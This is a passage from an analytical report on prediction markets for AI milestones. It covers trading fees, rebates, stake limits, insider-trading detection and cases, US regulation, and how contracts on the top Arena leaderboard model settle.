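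A flat fee per contract takes the largest share of the stake on unlikely outcomes. Kalshi used to charge makers a quarter of a cent per contract in some markets, which InGame calculated was a quarter of the stake on an event with a 1% chance. The professional bettor Rufus Peabody complained that this made golf tournaments unusually expensive, since most golfers in a large field are long shots. A question that lists thirty AI companies has the same problem. Rounding fees up to the next cent also takes a large share of tiny trades. Under Kalshi's formula, the fee on a single contract at 5 cents is a third of a cent, but the trader pays a whole cent, a fifth of the stake.

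### The errors that fees protect

A taker who holds to settlement can expect to profit from buying YES only if the true chance exceeds the price plus the fee, and from buying NO only if it is below the price minus the fee. If the true chance lies between those two points, no such taker gains by correcting the price. At a price of 50 cents, this range is 48.75% to 51.25% with Polymarket's technology rate and 48.25% to 51.75% on Kalshi. At 5 cents, it is about 4.76% to 5.24% on Polymarket and about 4.66% to 5.34% on Kalshi.

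The gap between the best offers is often a bigger obstacle to trading than the fee. In the market on Anthropic's valuation, a trader could buy YES at 68.3 cents or NO at 37.3 cents. At the current rate of 0.05, the fee adds about 1.1 cents to the first price and 1.2 cents to the second. Trading is therefore profitable on average only if the true chance is above 69.4% or below 61.5%. Fees account for only 2.3 points of that 7.9-point range.

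Traders who don't want to wait for settlement pay a fee when they buy and another when they sell. Someone who buys at 50 cents and sells at 52, accepting other people's offers both times, pays about 2.5 cents in fees to gain 2 cents. On a contract that settles in several years, this discourages people who would otherwise correct a pricing error and then move their money elsewhere. Traders who hold until settlement give up the return they could have earned on savings, and over several years this leaves far larger errors uncorrected than the fee does.

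Fees take a larger share of the reward for correcting a small error than a large one. If a trader who undoes a push from 50% to 55% under Hanson's rule with b = 100 also paid Polymarket's technology fee, the trader would do best to stop at 51.25%, and the expected profit would fall from 50 cents to about 28 cents. The sponsor of such a market pays people to correct prices, and charging them a fee on each correction weakens that incentive. If the market needs a fee at all, the sponsor should pay it.

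Fees can still be useful for discouraging trades that exploit price delays. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* describes automated programs that traded Polymarket's contracts on whether a cryptocurrency would rise or fall in the next 15 minutes. The programs watched for brief delays between Polymarket's prices and those on cryptocurrency exchanges, bought when the odds were near even, and sold moments later. At least one account made thousands of such trades in a month and almost always won, at the expense of slower traders. Polymarket responded with a taker fee that was highest near even odds, where the programs operated.

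A fee of about a cent can remove a profit of the same size, but it can't protect makers on AI questions from someone who reads a release announcement a few seconds before they do. That person can pay 30 cents, plus a fee of 1.05 cents, for a share that is about to be worth a dollar.

Fees on Polymarket are too recent to have caused the long-run bias in its prices. According to the data company Dune, the exchange first charged takers on 7 January 2026. It extended fees to most subjects at the end of March, just after Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data end. *Polymarket Fee Rollout*, by Pine Analytics, puts the average fee at about 0.76% of the money takers traded and reports a negligible or slightly negative effect on growth. That finding is about trading volume, and fees may deter sports fans who bet for fun less than the few people who look for small errors in an obscure AI market.

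### Fees on profits and withdrawals

DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Fees* lists PredictIt's charges in February 2026 as 10% of gross profits and 5% of withdrawals, the highest combined rate among the political markets it compared. A buyer of 100 shares at 50 cents pays no fee at first, then a $5 profit fee if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the price matches the event's probability, the profit fee averages $2.50. For 100 shares at 5 cents, it is $9.50 with a 5% chance, or about 48 cents on average. In general, the profit fee on a share bought at price p averages 0.10 × p × (1 − p), which is Polymarket's formula with twice its technology rate.

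The withdrawal fee does more damage than the fee on profits because it applies to the stake as well as the profit. Suppose YES trades at 5 cents and a newcomer knows the event is impossible. The newcomer deposits $95, buys 100 NO shares and receives $100. PredictIt takes 50 cents of the $5 profit and then $4.98 of the $99.50 withdrawal, leaving $94.52, so the newcomer loses 48 cents on a correct bet.

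| Fees | Smallest overpricing worth correcting at 50 cents | Smallest overpricing worth correcting at 5 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, technology | 1.25 points | 0.24 points |
| Kalshi | 1.75 points | 0.34 points |
| PredictIt, if the trader leaves the money there | 2.6 points | 0.5 points |
| PredictIt, if the trader withdraws it afterwards | 5.4 points | None, even if the event is impossible |

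These figures ignore the gap between buy and sell offers, so the errors that persist in practice are larger. Under PredictIt's rules, a price of 5 cents on an AI disaster could last even if every outsider knew the true chance was zero.

A fee on gross profits also helps pricing errors persist in lists of exclusive outcomes, because traders can't deduct their losses on the losing side of a combined bet. Suppose exactly one of five companies will lead a benchmark, and YES on each trades at 22 cents. The prices add up to 110%, so a trader can buy NO on all five for $3.90 and is certain to receive $4.00. PredictIt would take 10% of the 22-cent profit on each of the four winning shares, or 8.8 cents in total, leaving a gain of 1.2 cents. Readers of such a market should divide each price by the total before treating it as a probability.

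Fees help explain why prices differed between exchanges in 2024. If YES costs 55 cents on PredictIt and NO on the same question costs 40 cents elsewhere, buying both costs 95 cents and pays $1. But if the PredictIt share wins and the trader withdraws the money, fees of about 9 cents turn the 5-cent profit into a loss.

A regulated exchange can charge low fees. In spring 2026, Polymarket US's *Trading Fee Schedule* set a taker fee of 0.10% of the stake, or 5 cents on 100 shares at 50 cents, and a rebate for makers at the same rate. According to River Markets, the exchange's fee has since varied by subject.

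### Paying makers out of the fees

A maker rebate gives part of the taker's fee to the person whose offer the taker accepted. This is meant to encourage makers to quote buy and sell prices closer together, so that takers recover some of the fee through the narrower gap. Whether this works for AI questions depends on who qualifies for the rebate.

Until 20 November 2026, Polymarket's *Maker Rebates Program* paid 25% of the taker fees in each technology market to that market's makers, in proportion to the fees their offers had generated. A maker who sold 100 shares at 50 cents generated a $1.00 fee and received 25 cents, regardless of how much else they traded.

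The new scheme bases rebates on volume. Polymarket's standard rebates start at $200,000 of weighted volume in 30 days, counted across all eligible markets. In its example, a maker in the fourth tier receives 15% of the fees. On the same trade at 50 cents, that maker now receives about 19 cents of the $1.25 fee, and a maker below the threshold receives nothing unless a special campaign applies. The whole market on Anthropic's valuation had drawn only about $320,000 by early November. A specialist who quotes prices only on AI questions will struggle to qualify, but a firm that quotes on thousands of sports and cryptocurrency contracts will qualify easily and can add AI questions as a sideline.

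Even for market makers who qualify, the rebate is small compared with the losses to better-informed traders that it has to offset. A rebate of 19 cents per 100 shares lets a maker narrow the gap between its buying and selling prices by less than 0.4 cents. If one trader in ten already knows the outcome, the maker needs a gap of 10 cents on an even-odds contract to break even.

Market makers also earn rebates only when someone accepts their offers, which rarely happens on a question with little trading. Requiring makers to quote prices suits such questions better. Kalshi's *Initial Market Maker Program*, which started in March 2024 with a two-year term, required participating firms to quote prices in designated contracts during specified hours. A sponsor could pay for the same service on a handful of AI questions and would know in advance when prices would be available.

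Polymarket also pays rebates to takers. In August 2026, its *Taker Rebate Program* returned between 3% and 50% of qualifying takers' fees, and the top rate required $10 million of weighted volume in 30 days. An AI researcher who trades once a year pays the full fee, while a professional pays as little as half. Worse, the weighting multiplies each stake by one minus the price, so a dollar spent at 5 cents counts almost twice as much towards the next tier as a dollar spent at 50 cents. An exchange that wanted to reduce the favourite-longshot bias would not reward purchases of unlikely outcomes in this way.

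### Limits on stakes

The Iowa markets limit each account to $500 and charge no trading fees. PredictIt opened in 2014 with permission from the CFTC, which limited each person to $850 per contract and each contract to 5,000 people. In 2025 the CFTC raised the limit per person to $3,500 and dropped the limit on the number of people. Kalshi sets limits contract by contract. In its filings it has commonly set them at $25,000 per member on each outcome, but it allowed individuals to hold positions worth millions of dollars on the 2024 presidential race.

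The case for limiting stakes is clearest in a small market. In Manski's model, the price equals the share of the money that belongs to YES buyers. Suppose traders have staked $30,000 on an AI question and the price is 30 cents. A very rich trader then arrives who will buy YES at any price, and an honest expert has worked out that the true chance of YES is 40%. The table gives the price after the rich trader has staked the maximum allowed, and the expert's expected profit from staking the maximum at 30 cents.

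| Most that one person may stake | Price after the rich trader buys YES | Expert's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| $500 (Iowa) | 31.1% | $167 |
| $850 (PredictIt until 2025) | 31.9% | $283 |
| $3,500 (PredictIt since 2025) | 37.3% | $1,167 |
| $25,000 (common on Kalshi) | 61.8% | $8,333 |

In practice, the expert cannot capture the last of the profit, and has no reason to buy more once an added $5,000 has brought the price to 40 cents. A limit of about $5,000 would therefore not restrict this expert, and it would also stop the rich trader at 40 cents. A limit of $25,000 would not help an ordinary expert correct the price any further, but it would let one person take over the market.

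With a $5,000 limit, an insider who knows that the event will happen can move the price only to 40%, although it should be close to 100%. Low limits also reduce the reward for research. Few people who understand AI evaluations would spend several days on a question for an expected $167.

The Iowa record suggests that small stakes can be enough when the relevant information is public and many people follow it for its own sake, as they did with presidential campaigns, which newspapers covered every day. This is less true of a lab's release schedule, where the few people who know the answer would have to risk their jobs to win about a thousand dollars. An $850 limit would have prevented the trader who lost about $4 million on Romney in 2012 from moving Intrade's price much. But a limit that strict would also have stopped the French trader who bet on Trump in 2024, because paying for private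 polls, as he did, would have made no sense with so little at stake.

Le's results on trade size offer some support for limits. Prices in Kalshi's political markets were too close to 50%, and much more so in trades of over 100 contracts than in trades of a single contract. Ignoring any general tilt towards YES or NO, a price of 70 cents corresponded to a chance of about 81% in the large trades and 73% in the single-contract ones. Standard theory predicts the opposite, since people with better information should trade more. But the pattern was not reliable on Polymarket and hardly appeared in other subjects. The large trades also start at 101 contracts, which cost at most $101, far below any of the limits above, so the finding is not direct evidence about very large traders.

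Dollar limits on stakes favour YES buyers when an event is unlikely. At a price of 5 cents, someone with an $850 limit can hold 17,000 YES shares, while someone who thinks the event impossible can hold only 894 NO shares at 95 cents. It therefore takes 19 sceptics at the limit to offset one enthusiast. Exchanges can avoid this by setting the same limit in shares for both sides instead. PredictIt's old cap on the number of traders in a contract was harder to justify, because a full contract could shut out a newcomer with better information.

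For a small AI market, the sponsor could cap each person's stake at a share of what others have staked, such as a sixth, so that the limit rises as the market grows. With the price at 30 cents, one person could then move it by about ten points at most. The exchange would also have to stop people from getting around the limit by opening several accounts.

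## Trading records and legal cases: anonymity and insiders

A limit on each person's stake works only if the exchange can tell people apart, and on Polymarket's main exchange one person can hold many wallet addresses. But the public ledger records every address's trades, so outsiders can study the whole trading history without knowing who the traders are. Several researchers have used this history to work out which traders make prices accurate and how many of them are insiders.

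### Who makes prices accurate

In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram describes a 2026 study, written with three co-authors, of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.76 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025. About 3% of accounts made persistent profits, and their trades caused most of the movement of prices towards the right value. The majority supplied most of the trading volume without improving accuracy, and their losses funded the profits of the 3%.

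A list of the most profitable accounts would mix skilled traders with lucky ones, so *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) compares each account with 10,000 simulated copies of itself. Each copy trades in the same markets at the same size, price and time, but a coin toss decides whether it buys or sells. All trades on one event share a coin toss, so a trader who buys "Trump wins" and sells "Harris wins" doesn't get credit for two correct guesses. The paper calls an account skilled if fewer than 5% of its copies did as well.

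A trader who guesses at random on ten unrelated, equal-sized bets at 50 cents would win nine or more about 1% of the time and eight or more 5.5% of the time. Nine wins would therefore pass a test for skill at the 5% significance level, but eight would not. A trader who is right 55% of the time would need about 270 such bets to have an even chance of passing.

The test classed 3.14% of accounts as skilled winners. This alone is not evidence of skill, because about 5% of tested accounts would pass if everyone were guessing. The better evidence is that 44% of the accounts that passed on one set of events passed again on a different set, compared with about 5% expected by luck. In published studies of mutual funds, about 10% of skilled managers keep that status.

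If the test works as Nechepurenko describes, however, an account can pass it by making safe bets without any skill. Suppose an account buys twenty unrelated contracts at 97 cents, and each has exactly a 97% chance of paying out. All twenty pay out 54% of the time, and then almost no copy does as well, because copies lose money on every contract they sell. The account passes, and has the same 54% chance of passing again on twenty more. Safe bets can't easily explain another of the study's findings, that skilled accounts' trades predict later price changes, because buying at a correct price doesn't predict them.

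The study presents its result as a challenge to the idea that crowds are wise, but *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) treats it as the way markets normally work. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices can't contain all available information, because then nobody would earn anything by doing research. Traders who do research need others to lose money to them, and on Polymarket they profit from the crowd, which supplies about 70% of the volume. The skilled accounts traded in 78 markets each on average and profited by reacting faster to public news, comparing linked contracts and betting against common biases.

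Without a sponsor's subsidy, traders like these have little reason to trade on an obscure AI question, so the finding may not apply to such questions. The study also pools markets on sports, politics and cryptocurrency, where people gain an edge in quite different ways, and Nechepurenko argues that a result for the whole exchange may not hold in any one subject.

### Looking for insiders in the records

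The skill test covers only accounts that traded on at least ten events, which excludes an insider who trades once on a single piece of information. To find such insiders, the April 2026 version of the study screened separately for large, confident trades by recently opened accounts that were used for a single event and then abandoned. It flagged 1,950 accounts. Macey and Enriques cite a June version that flagged 967. These accounts made 0.2% of the trades by value and 1.3% of the profits, and they appeared in 6% of markets.

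The number of suspects halved in two months, which shows how much the count depends on the definition. Nechepurenko also notes that nobody has measured what share of the flagged accounts belong to real insiders. In one encouraging check, the screen flagged three accounts that bet on the US operation against the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, and the main account's profit matched the sum in a later indictment to the dollar.

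Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, used a different screen and got a much larger figure. They scored each pairing of a wallet with a market on five signals: the size of the bet relative to other people's bets, its size relative to the trader's usual bets, its profit, its timing, and how one-sided the trading was. Between February 2024 and February 2026, they flagged 210,718 pairs as suspicious. Those pairs won 69.9% of the time and earned about $143 million.

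The win rate is less impressive than it looks, partly because profit is one of the five signals, so the screen favours winners. Even without inside information, a trader who pays 75 cents should win 75% of the time. According to Macey and Enriques, the prices the flagged traders paid implied that 74.35% of them would win, and 75.03% did.

The dollar gains were more striking. The pairs with the highest scores earned $171.8 million more than their prices implied, while the rest earned $52.8 million less. This fits a small group of very well-informed traders among many ordinary gamblers, but it can't show whether those traders were insiders or good researchers. Mitts and Ofir's own summary calls $143 million a conservative lower bound on anomalous profit, but Macey and Enriques report that the full paper says the figure is not a measure of insider profits. Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua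 Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading* quotes Mitts as saying the scope of the problem is open for debate.

Nechepurenko took the market as the unit instead of the trader. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, defines a leakage score, which measures how much of a price's total movement happened before the news was public:

leakage = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price)

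If a contract on a model release opens at 20 cents, stands at 60 cents when the lab makes its announcement and then pays $1, the score is 0.4/0.8, or one half. A high score can mean that insiders were trading or that outsiders had worked out the answer.

The score can mislead on contracts with a deadline, which include most of the documented insider cases and most AI milestones. Suppose a contract asks whether a lab will release a model within 100 days, the chance of a release is the same every day, and YES opens at 50 cents. After 70 days without a release, the correct price is about 19 cents. If the lab then releases the model unexpectedly, the score is −0.62, as though traders had been betting on the wrong answer. Nechepurenko corrected for this price decay, but the correction removed the negative scores in only some groups of markets.

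*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) could score only 88 of 12,708 markets on military, corporate and regulatory events, and only 12 of those scores held up when the assumed time of the news was changed slightly. Of 32 markets linked to publicly documented episodes of suspected insider trading, it could score just one, largely because the wording of many was too ambiguous to determine when the event had happened.

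*Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (Nechepurenko, 2026) works through one Iranian market, whose score depends heavily on when the measurement ends. The score was +0.11 when measured up to the day US forces entered Iran and −0.33 when measured up to an hour before settlement. An exchange could use such scores to choose markets for a closer look, but they can't show that an insider has traded.

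### Cases involving AI companies

Traders have several times bet on OpenAI's products as if they knew the company's plans. Mitts and Ofir mention a trader who seemed to have advance knowledge of its web browser. Bets placed before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 raised similar suspicions. Dubach reports in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that a tracking tool found accounts "oddly good at predicting OpenAI launch dates", and that at least one traded only on OpenAI events.

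Anyone who searches enough accounts will find some with excellent records by luck. If 10,000 people each guessed the answers to five even-odds questions about launches, about 312 would get all five right. A specialist may also do well by noticing public clues, such as a new model name in an app's code. Successful bets are therefore a reason to investigate, but they do not prove that an insider placed them.

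In February 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets. The dismissal is firmer evidence because an employer can check who had access to a plan and when. But it rests on a company's finding under its own rules, not a court's, and it doesn't show who placed the GPT-5.2 bets.

In May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York and the CFTC filed parallel criminal and civil actions against a Google software engineer. They allege that the engineer used internal systems to look up the unreleased rankings for Year in Search, Google's annual list of popular searches, and traded 23 related contracts with almost perfect accuracy, making about $1.2 million. Another software engineer had already drawn attention to the trades on X. These were still allegations when Macey and Enriques wrote in August 2026.

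| Case | What the trader made | What stands behind the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Bets before OpenAI's browser and GPT-5.2 | Not established | Outsiders' suspicion, from timing and results |
| OpenAI employee | Not established | The employer's own finding, reported February 2026 |
| Google engineer, Year in Search | About $1.2 million | Criminal and civil charges, May 2026 |
| US Army master sergeant, Maduro's capture | About $410,000 | Criminal and civil charges, April 2026 |
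| Former congressman George Santos, on attending a speech | About $17,600 | CFTC order by consent, July 2026 |

Only the last of the five rests on a regulator's finding. The CFTC found that Santos had posted misleading messages about whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address while trading on that question on Kalshi. He had to give up the profit, pay a further $17,500 and stop trading for three years.

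### Do insiders help the price?

Macey and Enriques argue for leaving well-informed traders alone. A share price helps to direct investment, but a prediction market produces nothing except its price, and people with better information improve it. In the hours before the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize was announced, the winner's price rose from under 2% to over 70%. They think the market worked as it should, and that any leak is a problem for the Nobel Institute. They would still punish people who break a duty of confidence.

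But prices don't always reflect what insiders know. One trader spent $38,533 on YES shares in a market on Maduro's capture, at an average of 7.4 cents each, and made a profit of about $485,000. These purchases apparently had little effect on the price. Insiders have good reason to buy quietly, because it keeps their shares cheap. Before the US and Israeli strike on Iran in February 2026, one suspicious account made its first trade 71 minutes before the news, when the price was 17%. Even if that trade had pushed the price to 90%, readers would have had only about an hour's notice.

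Insiders probably trade late in many markets on AI releases too. An employee who knows a launch date months ahead would have to lock up money and accept the risk that the company changes its plans, so it is safer to buy near the end. A regulator who wants to know what models will be able to do next year gains nothing from a price that becomes accurate the night before the launch. Research on public information can improve prices much earlier, and the 3% of accounts that are skilled seem to make their profits mainly from such research.

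Insiders also take money that would otherwise pay for that research, and they drive away casual bettors and market makers. Macey and Enriques answer that bettors who leave lose only some entertainment, and that exchanges earn their money from fees, so they have good reason to keep customers. This is less reassuring for a small market, such as a contract about one lab's launch. Suspected insiders took only 1.3% of all profits on Polymarket, but they could take nearly all the profits on such a contract, and skilled outsiders would then stop trading it.

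The third harm is to whoever owns the secret. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) identifies 152 suspicious wallets in Polymarket's military markets and warns that foreign armed forces can watch insiders' bets as easily as speculators can. Rival labs could likewise learn from a sudden price jump that a competitor is about to release a model, and rush to release their own.

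Macey and Enriques make an exception for contracts on specific corporate events, such as a merger, where they think trading on misused information may deserve as much scrutiny as it gets on the stock market. They describe these contracts as a tiny fraction of the whole, but they are a large part of the contracts on AI, because a single company decides when to release a model. Their argument for tolerance therefore applies better to a contract on the best score on a public test than to one on a single lab's plans. NC State's *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (2026) adds that the almost unlimited variety of contracts greatly increases the number of people who hold privileged information about at least one of them.

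### When a trader can change the outcome

A lab employee who knows a launch date can often influence it, unlike the Google engineer, who allegedly knew a ranking that was already final. The more shares the employee holds, the more tempting this becomes. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen modelled the problem in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (2007) and worked out how much manipulation to expect in equilibrium and how it affects prices.

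Suppose an engineer can quietly delay a launch, which cuts the chance of meeting Friday's deadline from 80% to 30%. Each NO share the engineer holds becomes worth 50 cents more on average. If losing the job would cost the engineer $300,000, the delay is profitable only if the engineer holds enough shares, and how many is enough depends on the chance of getting caught.

| Chance of getting caught | NO shares needed before a delay pays | Cost of those shares at 20 cents each |
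|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30,000 | $6,000 |
| 20% | 120,000 | $24,000 |
| 50% | 300,000 | $60,000 |

PredictIt's old $850 limit would have kept the engineer far below all of these figures. The $25,000 limit common on Kalshi would allow enough shares for the first two. Raising the chance of detection from 5% to 50% has the same effect as cutting the engineer's possible holding to a tenth, so a market that can't identify its traders needs much stricter limits than one that can.

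If other traders see one chance in five that someone who can delay the launch holds enough NO shares to profit from doing so, they should pay 70 cents for YES instead of 80. The price is then an accurate forecast, but the market has made the launch less likely. An engineer who holds YES shares is tempted to rush the launch or skip a test, which would be worse than a delay if the AI model is dangerous.

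Macey and Enriques would bar exchanges from listing contracts whose payoff one person or a small group controls, because rigging is often hard to prove afterwards. They compare such contracts to life insurance on a stranger, which English law declared void in 1774 because it gave the buyer an interest in the stranger's death. Their examples include a single baseball pitch, an outage of a particular website, and the words a chief executive will say on an earnings call. On one such call, the head of a large cryptocurrency exchange read out the whole list of words that people had bet on. Macey and Enriques would allow exceptions where independent verification, limits on stakes or a ban on certain participants removes the danger.

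By this standard, a contract on whether a named AI service will suffer an outage this week should not exist. A contract on whether one lab will release a model by a given day is doubtful. A contract on how many of ten labs will release a model this year is much safer, because no employee controls the answer, but it is less informative about any one lab. If the sponsor needs a contract on a single lab, it can bar the lab's staff, contractors and suppliers from trading, choose a deadline months away, and keep stakes low.

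### Who knows the traders' names

Enforcing a ban on trading by lab employees requires knowing which traders work at the lab. Existing exchanges handle traders' identities in two main ways, and a third arrangement combines them.

| Arrangement | Who can connect a trade to a person | What outsiders can study |
|---|---|---|
| Public records under pseudonyms (Polymarket's main exchange) | Nobody directly, though investigators can trace funds | The full history of every account |
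| Verified identity, private records (Kalshi) | The exchange, and regulators through it | Prices and trades, but not who made which |
| Verified to the operator, pseudonyms for everyone else | The exchange, and regulators through it | The full history of every account |

Anyone can search the public trading records for suspicious trades, and outsiders found several of the best-known cases. Polysights, a tool built by one entrepreneur with the help of a $25,000 grant from Polymarket, flagged the bets on OpenAI's browser. The public ledger also lets traders copy suspected insiders, which may bring the insiders' information into the price sooner. But it can't show who owns an account, how the owner got the information, or whether the owner broke a promise by using it. Brattle's *Should Prediction Markets Allow Trading On Nonpublic Info* (2026) notes that Polymarket verifies identities less strictly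 than Kalshi and may therefore give insiders more opportunity.

Kalshi explicitly forbids trading on non-public information. It also bars some people from markets on events they take part in and has introduced checks on where customers work. These checks can stop a lab employee before they trade, which analyzing a ledger can't do. But people who read Kalshi's prices have to trust the exchange, because they can't see whether one person dominates a market. Brattle doubts that an exchange's own monitoring can reliably detect informed trading.

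Under the third arrangement, the operator checks each trader's identity and employer and assigns one permanent pseudonym, which appears beside every trade. Outsiders can then count the traders and search for suspicious patterns, and the operator can identify who is responsible. This arrangement would suit a small AI market run by a university or a public body. A researcher could bet against a powerful company without the company finding out, as long as the operator keeps the names secret.

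Public trading records can expose insiders at AI labs even when accounts are pseudonymous, because the labs are small communities. If only six people knew about a delay, their colleagues might guess which of them owned an account that sold on the same day. The operator could publish the account histories after the contract settles, and until then show only the number of traders and the largest trader's share of the positions. Comparing Polymarket with Kalshi can't show whose approach to anonymity gives better prices, because the two exchanges also differ in fees, customers and subjects.

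### Several accounts and fake trades

Verified identity also prevents one person from posing as many traders. Without it, an insider can split a large bet across ten new wallets so that each bet is too small to attract attention. Investigators can sometimes connect the wallets by tracing the source of the money, but they may not finish before the contract settles.

One person can also trade with themselves to make a market look busier than it is. This is a form of wash trading, which means buying and selling without taking a net position. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) look for groups of accounts that trade almost entirely with one another, a method first made public in November 2025. They estimated that this kind of trading on Polymarket began to rise in July 2024, peaked at nearly 60% of volume in December 2024, and made up about a quarter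 of volume over the exchange's whole history. Fortune (2025) reported that they stress these are estimates, because some honest strategies, such as automated market making, can look similar.

Wash traders may have had reasons unrelated to prices. Many cryptocurrency platforms reward active users with tokens, and Polymarket's users expected it to do the same. Macey and Enriques argue that such trades don't affect the price, because an exchange can create unlimited new shares, so a buyer can't create a shortage. But wash trades still mislead anyone who uses trading activity to judge how reliable a price is. In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment on Manifold, prices recovered better in markets with recent trading, but a manipulator could make a neglected market look active by trading between two wallets.

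Fees make trading with oneself more expensive, though much less so for unlikely outcomes. At Polymarket's current rate for technology markets, trading 100,000 shares this way costs $1,250 in taker fees at a price of 50 cents, but only about $50 at 1 cent. Either trade adds $100,000 to volume if each share counts at its full $1 payout, as it does in Pew's figures. A sponsor should therefore judge a market by how many verified people trade in it and how much money they have at risk, and should never pay rewards for volume.

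### What American law forbids

In the United States, it is legal to know more than the other side of a trade on a prediction market. Rule 180.1, the CFTC's main anti-fraud rule, covers people who deceive someone or break a duty to the source of their information. When the CFTC adopted the rule in 2011, it declined to require that all traders have equal access to information. An analyst may therefore trade on a release date predicted from public job advertisements, but an employee may not trade on one taken from a confidential plan.

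Prosecutors can also use the general law on wire fraud, but in 2025 a federal appeals court limited it by ruling in *United States v. Chastain* that confidential business information counts as property only if it has commercial value to the company it came from. A launch date usually has such value. It is less clear that an embarrassing safety test result does, although a trader could profit from knowing either. In *Event Contracts and Prediction Markets*, the law professor Coffee favours a simpler prohibition that wouldn't require prosecutors to prove a breach of duty. Macey and Enriques oppose any general ban on trading with non-public information, because it would also deter people who obtained the information honestly.

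Regulated exchanges must monitor trading, enforce their rules and list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. The CFTC reminded them of these duties in guidance issued in March 2026. Cornerstone Research's *Regulation of Trading in Prediction Markets* calls the emerging approach "exchange-first". The exchange is usually the first to investigate a suspicious account, and both Kalshi and Polymarket have suspended traders and referred cases to prosecutors.

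On 23 November 2026 the CFTC adopted permanent reporting rules for event contracts, replacing what Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File*, describes as nine years of temporary letters. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the rules move event contracts to the reporting system used for futures from 29 January 2027 and require exchanges to collect data on their traders' identities. Regulated exchanges will therefore be unable to offer full anonymity. Traders who want it can still turn to platforms outside the CFTC's reach, and Mitts and Ofir warned in March 2026 that the uneven rules push insiders toward them.

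The other rule began as the June 2026 proposal that counted the risks of manipulation and insider trading against a contract. The CFTC approved the final version on 4 December (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). According to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026), it replaces blanket bans with a two-step public-interest test. It takes effect 60 days after publication (CoinLab, *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets*, 2026), so it was not yet in force in early December.

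The test applies to contracts that involve terrorism, war, gaming or unlawful acts. It could cover a contract on whether criminals will use an AI system to shut down a power grid, but probably not one on a model's release date or test score. For ordinary AI milestones, the main restrictions on a lab's staff remain Rule 180.1, the exchange's own bans and the employment contract. A lab that wants to keep its staff out of these markets can write a trading ban into their employment contracts and tell the exchanges which questions the ban covers.

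## Contract texts and settlements: how AI milestones are resolved

A market's price isn't useful if the contract pays on something other than what its title suggests, even if the lab's staff are kept out of the market. The monthly "best AI model" contracts show how easily this happens. Kalshi and Polymarket both settle them using the text leaderboard of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a public website where visitors compare AI models, but the two exchanges can still reach different results from the same table.

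### One leaderboard, several payouts

Under Kalshi's contract text, *TOPMODEL*, each YES share is tied to one model and pays $1 if that model is first in Arena's "Rank (UB)" column at 10 a.m. Eastern time on the stated date. Ties go to the model with the higher Arena score, then the one with more votes, then the one released earlier. A contract still applies to its model if the developer renames it, and later revisions to the leaderboard don't count.

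A model's "Rank (UB)" is one plus the number of models that beat it by more than the margins of error, so several models can share first place. The model with the highest score is always one of them, and the tiebreak is score, so the contract almost always resolves to that model.

Polymarket's main version resolves to a company. Under the June 2026 rules in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?*, the winner was the company whose model ranked first on Arena at noon Eastern time with "style control" off. Style control corrects scores for the length and formatting of answers. Polymarket breaks a tie on rank by score, including decimals that Arena doesn't display, and then by alphabetical order of company names.

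Two of its 2025 contracts had different rules for ties. In Polymarket Explorer's *Will Meta have the top AI model on September 30?*, alphabetical order decided any tie on score. In Polymarket Explorer's *Will xAI have a #1 AI model this year?*, a tie for first place was enough for YES. Suppose that models from Anthropic, Google and xAI tie for first with a displayed score of 1,530, that xAI's model has the most votes, and that Google's has the highest score before rounding. If the exchanges go by the displayed score unless their rules mention decimals, the four contracts pay four different ways:

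| Contract | What breaks the tie | Who gets paid |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, named model | Most votes | Holders of xAI's model |
| Polymarket, June 2026 | Highest unrounded score | Holders of Google |
| Polymarket, September 2025 | Alphabetical order | Holders of Anthropic |
| Polymarket, all of 2025 | Nothing, since a tie is enough | Holders of all three |

Ties this close are probably rare. Whether a contract names a model or a company matters much more often, as the monthly results in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) show. In July, September and October 2026, the top model was one that Kalshi hadn't listed, so all its contracts for those months settled NO, and a trader who bought YES on every one lost the whole stake. Polymarket, which listed companies, paid holders of Anthropic in July and September and holders of Google in October.

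Readers of Kalshi's prices can make a related mistake by dividing each price by the total when the list of outcomes is incomplete. If three listed models trade at 40, 25 and 15 cents, the missing 20 cents may be the chance that an unlisted model wins, in which case dividing would wrongly raise the favourite from 40% to 50%. Polymarket has tried a named-model contract that solves this problem with an "Other" option, but Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20?* shows only about $8,000 of trading by 105 people.

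The rules also change from month to month. Polymarket used the leaderboard with style control off in September 2025, on for *Will OpenAI have the top AI model on October 31?* (Polymarket Explorer), and off again by June 2026. The rules for *Will Mistral AI have the top AI model on December 31?* (Polymarket Explorer) refer only to "Company B", a placeholder that Polymarket could later replace with a company's name.

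If Arena shuts down for good, traders' risks depend on the contract. Polymarket would turn to another source under its June 2026 rules but pay holders of "Other" under its December 2026 rules. Kalshi would decide the payouts itself.

### What first place on Arena measures

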